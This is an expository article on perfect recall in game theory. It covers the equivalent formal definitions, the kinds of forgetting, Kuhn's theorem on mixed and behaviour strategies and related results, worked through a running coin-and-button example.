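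The economist Reinhard Selten gave a definition in 1975 that uses choices instead of plans. As Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger restate it in terms of outcomes, any two choices *c* and *c*′ of the agent must satisfy

if *x* ⊆ *c*′ for some *x* in *P*(*c*), then *y* ⊆ *c*′ for every *y* in *P*(*c*).

*P*(*c*) is the information set at which *c* is available. If the move *x* lies inside *c*′, the agent selected *c*′ on the way to *x*. The condition requires that the agent also selected *c*′ on the way to every move that it cannot tell apart from *x*. Bonanno explains in the textbook *Game Theory* (2015) that this amounts to remembering because every node the player considers possible comes after the earlier action, so she knows that she took it.

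Battigalli and Generoso (2021), in *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, use the definition from Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook of 1994. It is based on the agent's *experience* at a move *x*, written *X*(*x*), which is the sequence of information sets the agent has passed through and actions it has taken on the way to *x*, including the information set of *x* itself. Perfect recall requires

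*X*(*x*) = *X*(*y*) whenever *x* and *y* are in the same information set.

This definition makes it easy to see what the agent has forgotten. If it has forgotten the coin, its experience is ({H}, a, {Ha, Ta}) at Ha and ({T}, a, {Ha, Ta}) at Ta. These differ in the first entry, which records what the agent knew when it pressed the button. If it has forgotten the button, its experience is ({H}, a, {Ha, Hb}) at Ha and ({H}, b, {Ha, Hb}) at Hb, which differ in the second entry, the action.

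The game theorist Andrés Perea proposed a shorter version in 2001. The paths from the root to any two moves in the same information set must contain the same collection of the agent's own choices. Perea doesn't need to list information sets, because each choice is available at only one. For the agent that has forgotten the coin, the collection is {press a after heads} at Ha and {press a after tails} at Ta. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) uses a similar definition, in which a player has perfect recall if all histories in an information set contain the same sequence of that player's information sets and actions.

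### Why the definitions are equivalent

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger were surprised by how little effort had gone into showing that the definitions are equivalent. They proved the equivalence for all discrete games, including games that never end and games with a continuum of options. They showed that Kuhn's definition implies Selten's, which implies Osborne and Rubinstein's, which in turn implies Kuhn's.

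Kuhn's condition implies that if *x* and *y* are in the same information set, a plan makes *x* possible exactly when it makes *y* possible. To derive Selten's condition from this, suppose *x* comes after the choice *c*′, but some outcome *w* still possible at *y* lies outside *c*′. Some combination of plans leads to *w*. If the path to *w* passes through the information set of *c*′, the agent's plan must select something other than *c*′ there. If it doesn't, we can change the plan to select something else there without affecting the path. In both cases the agent has a plan that makes *y* possible and *x* impossible, which contradicts Kuhn's condition.

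Now suppose that Selten's condition holds and that the agent made a decision at *x*′ before it reached *x*. By Selten's condition, the choice at *x*′ that leads towards *x* contains every move in the information set of *x*. The agent has therefore made the same choice on the way to all of these moves, which is how Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger restate Osborne and Rubinstein's definition.

To return to Kuhn's condition, take a plan that makes *x* possible. At each of the agent's earlier moves on the way to *x*, the plan selects the choice that leads to *x*. Each of these choices also contains every other move *y* in the same information set as *x*, so the plan makes *y* possible too, and whether the agent reaches it depends on chance and the other agents.

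The argument works in infinite games because the trees are discrete. Discreteness guarantees that if a move lies inside one of the agent's choices, the agent selected that choice at a definite earlier move. It also helps ensure that every outcome results from some combination of plans. Perea's version follows because Selten's condition, applied to all the agent's choices at once, means that any two moves in an information set come after the same choices.

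### A test that uses only choices

Two nodes in a tree are either disjoint or nested, meaning that one contains the other. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove that an agent has perfect recall exactly when its choices, written as sets of outcomes, also have this property. For any two of its choices *c* and *c*′,

if *c* ∩ *c*′ ≠ ∅, then *c* ⊆ *c*′ or *c*′ ⊆ *c*.

The coin example satisfies perfect recall when the agent has full memory. The agent has four choices of button, such as {HaH, HaT} for pressing a after heads, and no two of them share an outcome. Each of its eight possible guesses contains a single outcome, so it lies inside one of the button choices. The other three versions violate perfect recall, and in each of them "press a after heads" is part of a pair of choices that fails the condition.

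| Version | Choice of button | Choice of guess | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full memory | {HaH, HaT} | {HaH} | nested |
| Coin forgotten | {HaH, HaT} | {HaH, TaH} | share only HaH |
| Button forgotten | {HaH, HaT} | {HaH, HbH} | share only HaH |
| Both forgotten | {HaH, HaT} | {HaH, HbH, TaH, TbH} | share only HaH |

In the last three rows, the guess leaves out HaT, so it doesn't contain the choice of button. The guess also includes at least one outcome in which the agent didn't press a after heads, so the choice of button doesn't contain the guess.

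Each forgetful version has exactly eight failing pairs, one for each outcome. Every path contains one choice of button and one guess, and in these versions that choice and that guess share no other path. The number of failing pairs therefore doesn't measure how much the agent has forgotten.

The test doesn't work with information sets in place of choices. Here *W*(*I*) is the set of outcomes whose paths pass through the information set *I*. If the agent has forgotten only the button, *W*({H}) and *W*({Ha, Hb}) are the same four outcomes, and the same holds for tails. All these sets are nested or disjoint even though the agent has forgotten the button. The version in which the agent has forgotten both the coin and the button also passes, because the paths of all eight outcomes pass through its only information set at the guess. Only the version in which the agent has forgotten just the coin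 fails the test.

*Perfect Recall* (Ritzberger, 1997) had already shown that one can define perfect recall through choices, without mentioning information sets. This definition is often easier to check than Kuhn's condition. For example, an agent with ten information sets and two choices at each has 1,024 plans but only 20 choices, which form 190 pairs.

Under perfect recall, the agent's choices look like a tree, possibly without a root. The choices that contain a given choice *c* form a finite chain, and they are the agent's own decisions on the way to *c*. A forgetful agent may have no single history leading to a choice. For example, for the agent that has forgotten the coin, the guess {HaH, TaH} can follow either "press a after heads" or "press a after tails".

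### What the agent knew, what it did and what came first

The four definitions don't distinguish between kinds of forgetting. *Recall in extensive form games* (Ritzberger, 1999) splits perfect recall into three parts: the agent's information sets have a consistent order in time, the agent doesn't forget what it knew, and it doesn't forget what it did. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes these parts as independent and defines them formally.

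Let *I* → *J* mean that some path passes through the information set *I* and later through *J*. The agent remembers what it knew if

*W*(*J*) ⊆ *W*(*I*) whenever *I* → *J*.

In words, the agent can still rule out at *J* every outcome it could rule out at *I*. The agent remembers what it did if knowing its own past actions would not let it divide any of its information sets further.

An agent that has forgotten how the coin landed fails the condition on knowledge, because it could rule out TaH at H but can no longer do so at {Ha, Ta}. It meets the condition on actions, because it pressed a on the way to both Ha and Ta. This requires actions to be labels such as "press a". If the agent remembered its choice as the set of outcomes {HaH, HaT}, it would also remember that the coin had landed heads.

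An agent that has forgotten the button meets the condition on knowledge, since *W*({Ha, Hb}) = *W*({H}). It fails the condition on actions, because remembering the button would separate Ha from Hb. The agent that has forgotten both fails both conditions.

The condition on order requires → to be a *strict partial order*, which means that no information set comes before itself, and that if *I* → *J* and *J* → *K*, then *I* → *K*. All four versions of the coin example satisfy this condition because the agent always presses a button before it guesses.

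The order can fail even when the condition on knowledge holds. Suppose an unseen coin determines the order of two yes-or-no questions, A and B. When the agent answers a question, it doesn't know whether it has already answered the other one, so it has one information set for each question. A → B holds because A comes first after heads, and B → A holds because B comes first after tails. If → were a strict partial order, transitivity would then require A → A, but no path reaches question A twice. The condition on knowledge holds because the paths to all eight outcomes pass through both information sets.

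In a practical case that Schlegel and Sun mention, people who want to record transactions on a blockchain send them to a waiting area called a mempool, and others decide the order in which to process them. The sender doesn't know which of two transactions will come first.

*Memory and perfect recall in extensive games* (Bonanno, 2004) characterises perfect recall with only two independent notions, memory of past knowledge and memory of past actions. The number of parts seems to depend on what counts as remembering an action. If it includes remembering whether one has acted at all, the agent with the two questions already lacks memory of past actions, because remembering that it had answered A would tell it that B comes second.

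Perfect recall also rules out absent-mindedness, in which a path passes through the same information set more than once. The agent's experience is longer at the second visit than at the first, so the two experiences differ. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* excludes absent-mindedness by assuming that players always know how many actions have been taken. This assumption is much weaker than perfect recall, and all the forgetful versions of the coin example satisfy it. The outcome-set account excludes absent-mindedness by definition, even for forgetful agents. Rapsch calls this the "Heraclitus property", after the philosopher said to have claimed that nobody steps into the same river twice.

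### Perfect information implies perfect recall

Perfect information implies perfect recall. If every information set contains a single move, Selten's condition holds trivially, because there is no second move *y* to compare with *x*.

Perfect recall does not imply perfect information. The agent that never sees the coin but remembers which button it pressed has imperfect information, since its information sets are {H, T}, {Ha, Ta} and {Hb, Tb}. But its choices are still nested or disjoint. "Press a" is {HaH, HaT, TaH, TaT}, which contains both guesses after pressing a, {HaH, TaH} and {HaT, TaT}. The same is true for b. Similarly, poker players who remember their cards and bets have perfect recall but don't know what the other players hold.

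The definitions cover only what an agent knew at its own moves. Suppose we remove the button from the example, so that the agent sees the coin, forgets how it landed and then guesses. Its only information set is {H, T}, and its two choices are disjoint, so it still formally has perfect recall. Battigalli and Generoso give an example with four players in which Dave watches Chloe's move while waiting for his turn, but forgets it before he acts. Dave has perfect recall in the usual model, but not in one that also records what players know while they wait.

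### Recall of chance and recall of actions

In a decision forest, an agent with full memory can fail the test for nested choices. For example, an agent that has seen the coin can choose "always press a" or "press a after heads and b after tails". Both choices contain HaH and HaT, but neither contains the other. Rapsch therefore compares choices within one scenario at a time and uses a separate condition for information about chance.

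Let *W*(ω) be the set of outcomes in the scenario ω. An agent has *perfect endogenous recall* if, for any two of its choices *c* and *c*′ and every scenario ω,

if *c* ∩ *c*′ ∩ *W*(ω) ≠ ∅, then *c* ∩ *W*(ω) and *c*′ ∩ *W*(ω) are nested.

An agent has *perfect exogenous recall* if, whenever it can settle an event *E* at one random move, it can still settle *E* ∩ *D*(*y*) at any later random move *y*. This is a condition on the agent's sigma-algebras, and five of the eight information structures in the two-step example satisfy it. An agent has perfect recall if it has both kinds.

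If the agent has forgotten how the coin landed, its guess of heads after pressing a is {HaH, TaH}. In the heads scenario only HaH remains, which lies in {HaH, HaT}, so the agent has perfect endogenous recall. It lacks perfect exogenous recall because it could settle the event {heads} at *press* but can't at *guess after a*.

If the agent has forgotten the button, its sigma-algebras stay the same, so exogenous recall is perfect. But endogenous recall fails, because in the heads scenario its guess of heads is {HaH, HbH}, which overlaps {HaH, HaT}, and neither set contains the other. If the agent has forgotten both the coin and the button, both kinds of recall fail.

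In the coin example, this division matches Ritzberger's distinction between what the agent knew and what it did. The two no longer match when there are several agents. Suppose an agent watches a friend press a button, makes a decision, and then forgets which button the friend pressed. In Ritzberger's terms, the agent has forgotten something it knew. In Rapsch's terms, endogenous recall has failed, because the lost information is about an action rather than chance.

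An agent with exogenous recall keeps its old information when it gets new information. Suppose the scenario is a number from 00 to 99, and the agent knows only the first digit at its first decision and only the second digit at its second. Exogenous recall fails because the agent no longer knows the first digit at its second decision, even though it can still distinguish ten groups of numbers, as many as before. If it kept the first digit when it learned the second, it could tell all 100 numbers apart, and exogenous recall would hold.

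Rapsch also proves that perfect information implies perfect recall in a forest. An agent with perfect information about chance can settle every event *E* within *D*(*x*) at each random move *x*. It can therefore settle *E* ∩ *D*(*y*) at any later move *y*.

### Do the rules or the players determine what players remember?

In Kuhn's explanation of perfect recall, players are "allowed by the rules of the game to remember" what they knew and chose at their earlier moves. Battigalli and Generoso object that it is unclear how rules could stop a player from remembering, since memory is a trait of the player. They propose a *separation principle*, under which the description of a game's rules should not depend on who plays it. Game theorists already treat attitudes to risk this way, describing the monetary prizes first and adding each player's preferences over them afterwards.

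Information sets violate this principle because they combine what a player could observe with what the player remembers. In one of Battigalli and Generoso's examples, Alice leaves home, can't remember whether she locked the door, and must decide whether to go back and check. The model puts the moves "locked" and "not locked" into one information set. The same tree would fit a couple in which one partner leaves last and the other later wonders whether the door is locked, although in that case nobody has forgotten anything.

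Battigalli and Generoso's model represents information and memory separately. The rules specify which message each player receives after each sequence of actions. The player also learns from the message which actions are available. The messages a player has received and the actions the player has taken form a *personal history*. A *memory correspondence* *M* assigns to each personal history *h* the set *M*(*h*) of histories that the player cannot rule out after *h*. Perfect memory means that *M*(*h*) = {*h*}. Battigalli and Generoso assume only that players always remember the latest message.

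In the coin example, the agent receives the message "heads" or "tails", presses a button, and then receives the message "guess now". The rules are the same in all four versions. The table shows how different memories produce the four versions if the actual history is (heads, a, guess now) and the agent remembers how many steps there were.

| What the agent retains | Histories it cannot rule out | Version |
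|---|---|---|
| Everything | (heads, a, guess now) | Full memory |
| Its actions and the latest message | (heads, a, guess now), (tails, a, guess now) | Coin forgotten |
| All messages but not its actions | (heads, a, guess now), (heads, b, guess now) | Button forgotten |
| Only the latest message | all four combinations of coin and button | Both forgotten |

If the last message is instead "the coin landed heads and you pressed a; guess now", the agent has the information sets of the full-memory version in all four rows, because it remembers the latest message and this message contains everything else. In a revised version of the paper, Battigalli and Generoso (2022) call such feedback *cumulative*. Chess feedback is cumulative in a tournament or on an online platform, where a log of all the moves is available. In a casual game, players see each move and the current position but must remember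 the earlier moves.

Perfect recall can therefore mean that the players have perfect memories, or that they are repeatedly reminded of everything under the rules. We can't tell which from the information sets. Battigalli and Generoso prove that information sets satisfy perfect recall exactly when some system of messages would produce them for players with perfect memory. Alice's information set cannot arise this way, because a player with perfect memory would remember locking the door. In their model, we can explain it only by assuming that Alice forgets.

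A model that separates memory from the rules can also describe kinds of forgetting that information sets cannot represent. Suppose a player sees a whole number and later cannot rule out any number within 1 of it. After seeing 4, the player considers 3, 4 and 5 possible, and after seeing 5, the player considers 4, 5 and 6 possible. Because these sets overlap without being equal, they don't form a partition, which information sets always do.

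The separation is less clear for cumulative feedback. A message that repeats everything, such as the full log of a chess game, may be long and complicated, and Battigalli and Generoso acknowledge that they replace an assumption about memory with an assumption that players can process such messages.

Rules can also determine what a player remembers if forgetting is itself an action. Schlegel and Sun start from a game with perfect recall and give a player a hypothetical pill. The player can take it once, before any of their moves, and has coarser information sets afterwards. The other players see whether the player takes it. Schlegel and Sun have AI agents in mind, for which rules that don't allow a player to remember are a practical possibility. Such an agent could run in a *trusted execution environment*, hardware that isolates a program from the computer's owner and lets outsiders verify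 which program is running. If that program deletes what it has learned, others can rely on the deletion, although researchers have found attacks that leak data from such environments.

### The forgetful player as a team

Kuhn's wording also makes sense if the "player" is a team. In bridge, two partners share a score but may not show each other their cards. If we model the partnership as a single player, this player "forgets" one partner's hand whenever the other has to decide.

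We can likewise retell the coin example with two people. One sees the coin and presses a button. The other sees the button but not the coin, and guesses. Both get 1 if the guess is right. If we treat the pair as a single player, it has the same information sets as the agent that has forgotten the coin, but each person taken separately has perfect recall, because each decides only once on any path. If the second person sees the coin but not the button, the pair matches the agent that has forgotten the button, and if the second person sees neither, it matches the agent that has forgotten both. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes more generally that one can write a team game as a decision problem with imperfect recall but without absent-mindedness.

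It matters, however, whether the team's members can change their plans together. *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* treats every information set as a separate agent. The agents that make up one player cooperate in the original game but decide independently in its *agent normal form*.

Suppose the first person always presses a and the second always guesses heads, so their expected payoff is 1/2. The first person can't improve it alone because the second ignores the button, and the second can't because the first presses a however the coin lands. Together they could get 1 by using the button to signal how the coin landed. A single forgetful agent can make this change when it plans ahead, but two people who decide independently may remain at 1/2.

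This can't happen to the same plan if the agent has full memory, because the agent at {Ta} can then, on its own, raise the payoff to 1 by guessing tails instead of heads. The team interpretation therefore explains where a forgetful player's information sets might come from, but one still has to specify whether the player can coordinate its decisions in advance.

### Does rationality require perfect recall?

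Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger write that, in a sense, a model without perfect recall "does not properly capture rational behavior", and they consider it mandatory to assume perfect recall. In 1997, Ritzberger had taken the more qualified view that perfect recall does not necessarily follow from rationality, because rationality doesn't imply that information sets have a consistent order. If information sets are partially ordered, in his view, one can argue that perfect recall does follow.

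The example with the two questions supports the first half of this view. Suppose a person writes down the answers to A and B at the same time and hands them to a clerk, who processes them in an unknown order. If the modeller puts the answers into the tree in the order the clerk processes them, the person fails the test for perfect recall without having forgotten anything or made a mistake.

For problems with a consistent order, the argument from rationality is that an agent should use all the information it has. If the agent could tell Ha from Hb by remembering its own past, a model that put both into one information set would misdescribe what the agent knows. Ritzberger (1999) states the condition as a requirement that the player be unable to refine her information from memory. The argument shows that a rational agent with a good memory has perfect recall, but not that a rational agent must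 have a good memory.

An agent that has forgotten both the coin and the button can still compare its eight plans and choose one with the highest expected payoff. All eight give 1/2, so any of them is optimal. The agent does worse than one with full memory because it has less information when it guesses. An agent that never saw the coin would also get 1/2. Calling the forgetful agent irrational would require a standard of rationality that covers both how well an agent stores information and how well it uses it.

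An agent may have good reason to give up perfect recall. Schlegel and Sun discuss a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow identified in markets for information. A buyer wants to inspect the information before paying for it, but once they have seen it they no longer need to pay, so the seller may refuse to show it. With the pill, the buyer can inspect the information and forget it if they decide not to buy. A rational buyer would choose to forget, because the seller would otherwise not agree to the inspection.

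## Randomised plans and Kuhn's theorem

A poker player who bets only with strong hands is easy to beat, because the other players learn to fold. Randomising therefore helps in many games, and an agent that acts in several steps can do it in two ways. With a *mixed strategy*, the agent picks one complete plan at random at the start and follows it to the end. With a *behaviour strategy*, it picks an action at random at each information set it reaches, independently of its earlier picks. Kuhn introduced perfect recall to determine when the two methods give the same results.

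Behaviour strategies are much shorter to write down than mixed strategies. In the coin example with full memory, a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of 64 plans. These probabilities add up to 1, so specifying them takes 63 numbers. A behaviour strategy takes only six, one for each information set.

Six numbers can't describe every lottery over plans. Suppose the agent draws "always press a" or "always press b" with probability 1/2 each. The button it presses after heads is the one it would have pressed after tails. Under a behaviour strategy, the choices after heads and after tails are independent. The difference doesn't matter here, because the coin lands only once and nobody can observe what the agent would have done if it had landed the other way.

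A correlation between two decisions on the same path is observable. Suppose the agent chooses with equal probability between the plans "press a and guess heads" and "press b and guess tails". If it remembers which button it pressed, it can produce the same pattern with separate lotteries, by pressing each button with probability 1/2 and then guessing heads after a and tails after b. If it has forgotten, it must use the same lottery for its guess after either button, so the guess cannot depend on the button.

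### The theorem and its history

Two strategies are *equivalent* if they give every node the same probability, whatever chance and the other agents do. Kuhn's theorem applies to finite trees in which the agent has at least two choices at each of its moves and no path passes through an information set twice:

every mixed strategy of the agent has an equivalent behaviour strategy ⇔ the agent has perfect recall.

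Thompson's RAND memorandum *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games* (1952) credits Kuhn with the proof that perfect recall is sufficient, and proves that it is also necessary. Kuhn's 1953 paper contains both directions. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2026) points out that well-known textbooks, and even Kuhn's own lecture notes, prove only sufficiency.

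Converting a behaviour strategy into a mixed one doesn't require perfect recall. Thompson attributes this result to Norman Dalkey. Let β(*c*) be the probability with which the agent selects the choice *c* when it can. The equivalent mixed strategy σ gives each plan *s* the weight

σ(*s*) = ∏ β(*s*(*I*)),

where the product runs over all the agent's information sets *I*.

For example, suppose an agent presses a with probability 0.7 after heads and 0.4 after tails, then forgets how the coin landed and guesses heads with probability 0.9 after a and 0.2 after b. The plan "a after heads, b after tails, guess heads after a and tails after b" gets the weight 0.7 · 0.6 · 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.3024. If the coin lands heads, four of the agent's 16 plans lead to HaH. Their weights add up to 0.7 · 0.9 = 0.63, because the probabilities at each of the two information sets off this path sum to 1. The behaviour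 strategy also leads to HaH with probability 0.63 when the coin lands heads.

This conversion can fail if a path passes through the same information set twice, because a player following a plan makes the same choice on both visits, while one using a behaviour strategy randomises again on the second. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger extend the result to infinite games in their outcome-set account, which excludes such paths by definition.

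### From one lottery to many

The harder direction starts from a mixed strategy σ and looks for an equivalent behaviour strategy. Let *S*(*x*) be the set of the agent's plans that allow the move *x*, meaning that *x* is possible under them in Kuhn's sense. Let *S*(*x*, *c*) be the plans in *S*(*x*) that also select *c* at *x*, and write σ(*S*) for the total weight of the plans in a set *S*. The probability of the choice *c* is then

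β(*c*) = σ(*S*(*x*, *c*)) / σ(*S*(*x*)).

If the denominator is zero, the agent never reaches *x* and can use any lottery there.

Suppose an agent with full memory draws one of three plans:

- with probability 0.5, press a and guess what the coin showed;
- with probability 0.2, press a and guess the opposite;
- with probability 0.3, press b and guess what the coin showed.

All three plans allow H, and those that press a have a total weight of 0.7, so the agent presses a with probability 0.7. Only the first two allow Ha, and only the first guesses heads there, so the agent guesses heads at Ha with probability 0.5/0.7 = 5/7. At Hb it guesses heads with probability 1. If the coin lands heads, the behaviour strategy leads to HaH with probability 0.7 · 5/7 = 0.5, to HaT with probability 0.7 · 2/7 = 0.2 and to HbH with probability 0.3, as the mixed strategy does.

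To prove the equivalence in general, take any node *z*. Let *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ be the agent's own moves on the way to *z*, and let *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ be the choices that lead towards *z*. The behaviour strategy contributes the factor

β(*c*₁) · … · β(*c*ₙ) = σ(*S*(*x*₁, *c*₁))/σ(*S*(*x*₁)) · … · σ(*S*(*x*ₙ, *c*ₙ))/σ(*S*(*x*ₙ))

to the probability of *z*.

A plan allows the agent's next move exactly when it allows the current one and selects the choice that leads to the next. So *S*(*x*₂) = *S*(*x*₁, *c*₁), *S*(*x*₃) = *S*(*x*₂, *c*₂) and so on, and each numerator cancels the next denominator. The product reduces to σ(*S*(*z*))/σ(*S*(*x*₁)). Every plan allows the agent's first move, so the denominator is 1 and the product equals σ(*S*(*z*)). This is the probability that the agent has drawn a plan that allows *z*, which is the factor the mixed strategy contributes. Chance and the other agents contribute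 the same factor in both cases. If σ(*S*(*z*)) is zero, the first zero numerator makes the whole product zero as well.

Perfect recall ensures that β(*c*) is well defined, which this calculation assumes. The formula for β(*c*) refers to one particular move *x*, but the agent must use the same lottery at every move in the information set, so the ratio must be the same at all of them. Under perfect recall, the agent has passed through the same information sets and made the same choices on the way to any two moves *x* and *y* that it can't tell apart. The same plans therefore allow both moves, so *S*(*x*) = *S*(*y*) and the ratios agree.

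### A button that reveals nothing

The step fails if the agent has forgotten the coin. Suppose it draws one of two plans with probability 1/2 each.

| Plan | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| a after heads, b after tails; guess heads after a and tails after b | HaH | TbT |
| b after heads, a after tails; guess tails after a and heads after b | HbH | TaT |

The guess is always right because the agent can work out how the coin landed from the button it pressed and the plan it drew. An onlooker who sees only the button learns nothing about the coin, since the agent presses each button with probability 1/2 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

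The formula for β now gives two values for one information set. The agent can reach Ha only under the first plan, where it guesses heads, so the formula gives heads probability 1 at Ha. The agent can reach Ta only under the second plan, where it guesses tails, so the formula gives heads probability 0 at Ta. The agent can't tell Ha from Ta, so it can't use both values.

No other behaviour strategy works either. Let the agent press a with probability *h* after heads and *t* after tails, and guess heads with probability *u* after a and *v* after b. Its guess is right with probability

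*W* = ½[*hu* + (1 − *h*)*v*] + ½[*t*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *t*)(1 − *v*)].

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

*W* = ½ + ½(*h* − *t*)(*u* − *v*).

The button reveals nothing about the coin if and only if *h* = *t*, and then *W* = 1/2. The agent is certain to be right only if (*h* − *t*)(*u* − *v*) = 1. It must then always press one button after heads and the other after tails, so anyone who knows its strategy can tell from the button how the coin landed.

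### When the difference matters

If the agent only wants to guess correctly, it doesn't need to randomise, because the first plan in the table is always right. More generally, the expected payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the expected payoffs of its plans, so at least one of those plans does as well as the mixture. Since a plan is a behaviour strategy in which every choice has probability 0 or 1, an agent that faces only chance can do as well with behaviour strategies as with mixed strategies, provided no path passes through an information set twice.

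This changes if an opponent watches the button. Suppose the opponent also guesses the coin, and the agent gains 1 if its own guess is right but loses 1 if the opponent's is. An opponent who knows *h* and *t* can guess the more likely side and be right with probability ½ + ½|*h* − *t*|. By the formula for *W*, the agent is right with at most this probability, so it can guarantee no more than 0 with a behaviour strategy. With the mixture of two plans, the agent is always right and the opponent is right half the time, so the agent's expected payoff is 1/2.

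This game has no Nash equilibrium in behaviour strategies. Whatever rule the opponent uses to guess from the button, its probabilities of being right against the two plans add up to 1, so at least one plan gives the agent 1/2 or more. In equilibrium the agent would get at least 1/2, because otherwise it would switch to that plan. But the opponent's best reply to any behaviour strategy leaves the agent with 0 or less. Foo and Schipper refer to an example by Philipp Wichardt (2008) that makes the same point about games without perfect recall.

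It isn't obvious that a forgetful agent can use such a mixture, because it has to remember which plan it drew even though it can't remember the coin. Foo and Schipper regard such mixtures as unplayable without perfect recall. Their example is a player who mixes "left after left" with "right after right" but has forgotten the first action when the second is due. One could reply that the player may write down the plan before the game starts. A team can likewise agree on a secret code in advance. But if its members can't agree on a common plan or communicate during play, they have to randomise separately, which Thompson gives as one reason to study behaviour strategies.

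Thompson also shows that players without perfect recall can sometimes do as well with behaviour strategies as with mixed ones. He calls a game structure *solvable by behaviour strategies* if, whatever the payoffs, every group of players can guarantee itself as much with either kind of strategy. A structure without perfect recall is solvable in this sense exactly when it matches some structure with perfect recall in what each group can guarantee. Kuhn's equivalence is stricter, because it requires the same probabilities at every node.

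### Why the converse holds

The general proof that perfect recall is necessary uses the same idea as the coin mixture. If the agent lacks perfect recall, then by Kuhn's definition some information set contains two moves *x* and *y* such that a plan *s*′ allows *y* but not *x*. Let *s* be a plan that allows *x* and selects the choice *c* at this information set, and let *s*′ select a different choice *d* there. The mixture uses each plan with probability 1/2.

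Whenever the agent reaches *x*, it is following *s*, so it never selects *d* there. If chance and the other agents lead it to *y*, it may be following *s*′, in which case it selects *d*. An equivalent behaviour strategy would have to give *d* probability zero because of *x* and positive probability because of *y*. In the coin example, *x* is Ha, *y* is Ta, *c* is "guess heads" and *d* is "guess tails".

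This argument works only if the agent has at least two choices at the information set. If it could only guess heads, forgetting the coin would not change what it could do.

### Infinitely many plans

With a continuum of options, even defining a mixed strategy is difficult. In the earlier example of a person who accepts or rejects an offered share, some plans leave the probability of acceptance undefined when the offer is random. According to Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, the game theorist Robert Aumann showed in 1961 that, in general, if the set of plans is large enough, probability distributions over it don't lead to distributions over outcomes.

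In 1964, Aumann solved this problem by modelling randomisation as a draw from outside the game. The agent draws a number *w* between 0 and 1 and lets its actions depend on *w* and on what it knows about the game. A mixed strategy is then a measurable function of the draw, and nobody has to define a probability distribution on the set of all plans. For the mixture in the coin example, the agent follows the first plan if *w* < 1/2 and the second otherwise. The drawback is that, if there are very many plans, a single draw can select only a small part of them with positive probability.

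Heymann and colleagues use a version in which each of a player's decisions has its own random number. Each decision may depend on all of these numbers under a mixed strategy, but only on its own number under a behaviour strategy. In the coin example, the mixed strategy works because the agent, when it guesses, can still use the number that determined its button.

Aumann proved that perfect recall is sufficient in games with infinitely many stages and a continuum of options at each. His result holds for a given strategy of the opponents, whereas in a finite tree one behaviour strategy is equivalent to the mixed strategy against all opponents. In 1974 Schwarz proved the converse for infinite games, under mild additional measurability assumptions.

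### Without a tree

Heymann and colleagues prove both directions of Kuhn's theorem in a version of Witsenhausen's intrinsic model, which assigns a separate agent to each of a player's decisions. Perfect recall in this model requires that the player's decisions can be ordered so that each agent knows everything the player's earlier agents knew and did.

The older results of Aumann and Schwarz allow a player to make a countably infinite number of decisions but fix their order in advance. Heymann and colleagues let the order depend on chance and on earlier actions but allow only finitely many decisions. As in Aumann's theorem, the behaviour strategy they construct may depend on what the other players do.

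Their earlier paper on finite games introduces a third way to randomise, the *product-mixed strategy*, in which each of the player's agents independently draws a complete rule for its own decision. In the coin example, one lottery selects a rule for the button, such as "a after heads and b after tails", and another selects a rule for the guess. The button choice after heads can be correlated with the one that would have been made after tails, but the button rule is independent of the guessing rule. Heymann and colleagues prove that, under perfect recall, every mixed strategy is equivalent to a product-mixed strategy and to a behaviour strategy.

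### Players who don't know what is possible

In the models so far, players know everything that could have happened, even if they don't know what has. Foo and Schipper extend the theorem to *unawareness*, where a player hasn't thought of some possible action. Their model contains several trees. The richest includes every physical move, and the others leave some out. At a move in the richest tree, a player's information set may lie in a poorer tree, which describes the game as the player currently sees it.

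A player can't draw from a lottery over plans that include actions it has never thought of. Foo and Schipper therefore interpret mixed strategies mainly as other people's conjectures about what the player will do. When players can be unaware of actions, perfect recall also requires that they never lose awareness of an action they once considered.

Perfect recall is still sufficient if the model also rules out delusions about the past. Suppose player 1 can choose "left", "middle" or "right", and player 2 has never thought of "right". After "middle", player 2 chooses *a* or *b*, and after *b* chooses again between *a*′ and *b*′. After "right", player 2 faces only the second decision but wrongly believes that player 1 chose "middle" and that they are choosing again after *b*.

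Now suppose player 2 mixes the plans (*a*, *a*′) and (*b*, *b*′) equally. After "middle", player 2 reaches the second decision only under the plan (*b*, *b*′), so an equivalent behaviour strategy must select *b*′ there with certainty. But after "right", the mixed strategy selects *a*′ half the time, so no behaviour strategy can match it after both moves. Foo and Schipper exclude this case by requiring that a player's information set always contain a copy of the move the player has actually reached.

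The converse fails even under this condition. In another of their examples, a player is at first aware of only two of her four actions. If she took either of the other two, she would become aware of both but would not know which one she had taken. She lacks perfect recall, yet her mixed and behaviour strategies are equivalent, because she can't take an action she is unaware of and so never reaches the information set where she would have forgotten which action she took. Foo and Schipper recover the converse by assuming that each player's awareness stays constant along every path. Assuming only that awareness never decreases isn't enough, as this example shows.

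### A-loss recall

Different kinds of forgetting limit an agent differently if it can use mixed strategies. *Behavior Strategies, Mixed Strategies and Perfect Recall* (Kaneko and Kline, 1995) introduced a memory condition called *A-loss*, which is weaker than perfect recall. *Simplifying Imperfect Recall Games* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2025) defines it as a condition on the sequences of choices an agent has made on the way to any two moves in the same information set. The two sequences must either be identical or first differ in two choices from the same earlier information set. The agent may have forgotten which choice it made there, but anything else it has forgotten must follow from that.

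An agent that has forgotten only the button has A-loss recall, because its histories at Ha and Hb first differ in the button it pressed at H. An agent that has forgotten the coin doesn't have A-loss recall, because it made its choices on the way to Ha and Ta at two different information sets, {H} and {T}. The agent that answers two questions in an unknown order doesn't have it either. When it answers B, it has either already answered A or made no choice at all, so one of its two possible histories is empty and has no choice to compare with the other.

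| Version | A-loss recall? | Can mixed strategies do all that they can with full memory? | Does every mixed strategy have an equivalent behaviour strategy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full memory | yes | yes | yes |
| Button forgotten | yes | yes | no |
| Coin forgotten | no | no | no |
| Both forgotten | no | no | no |

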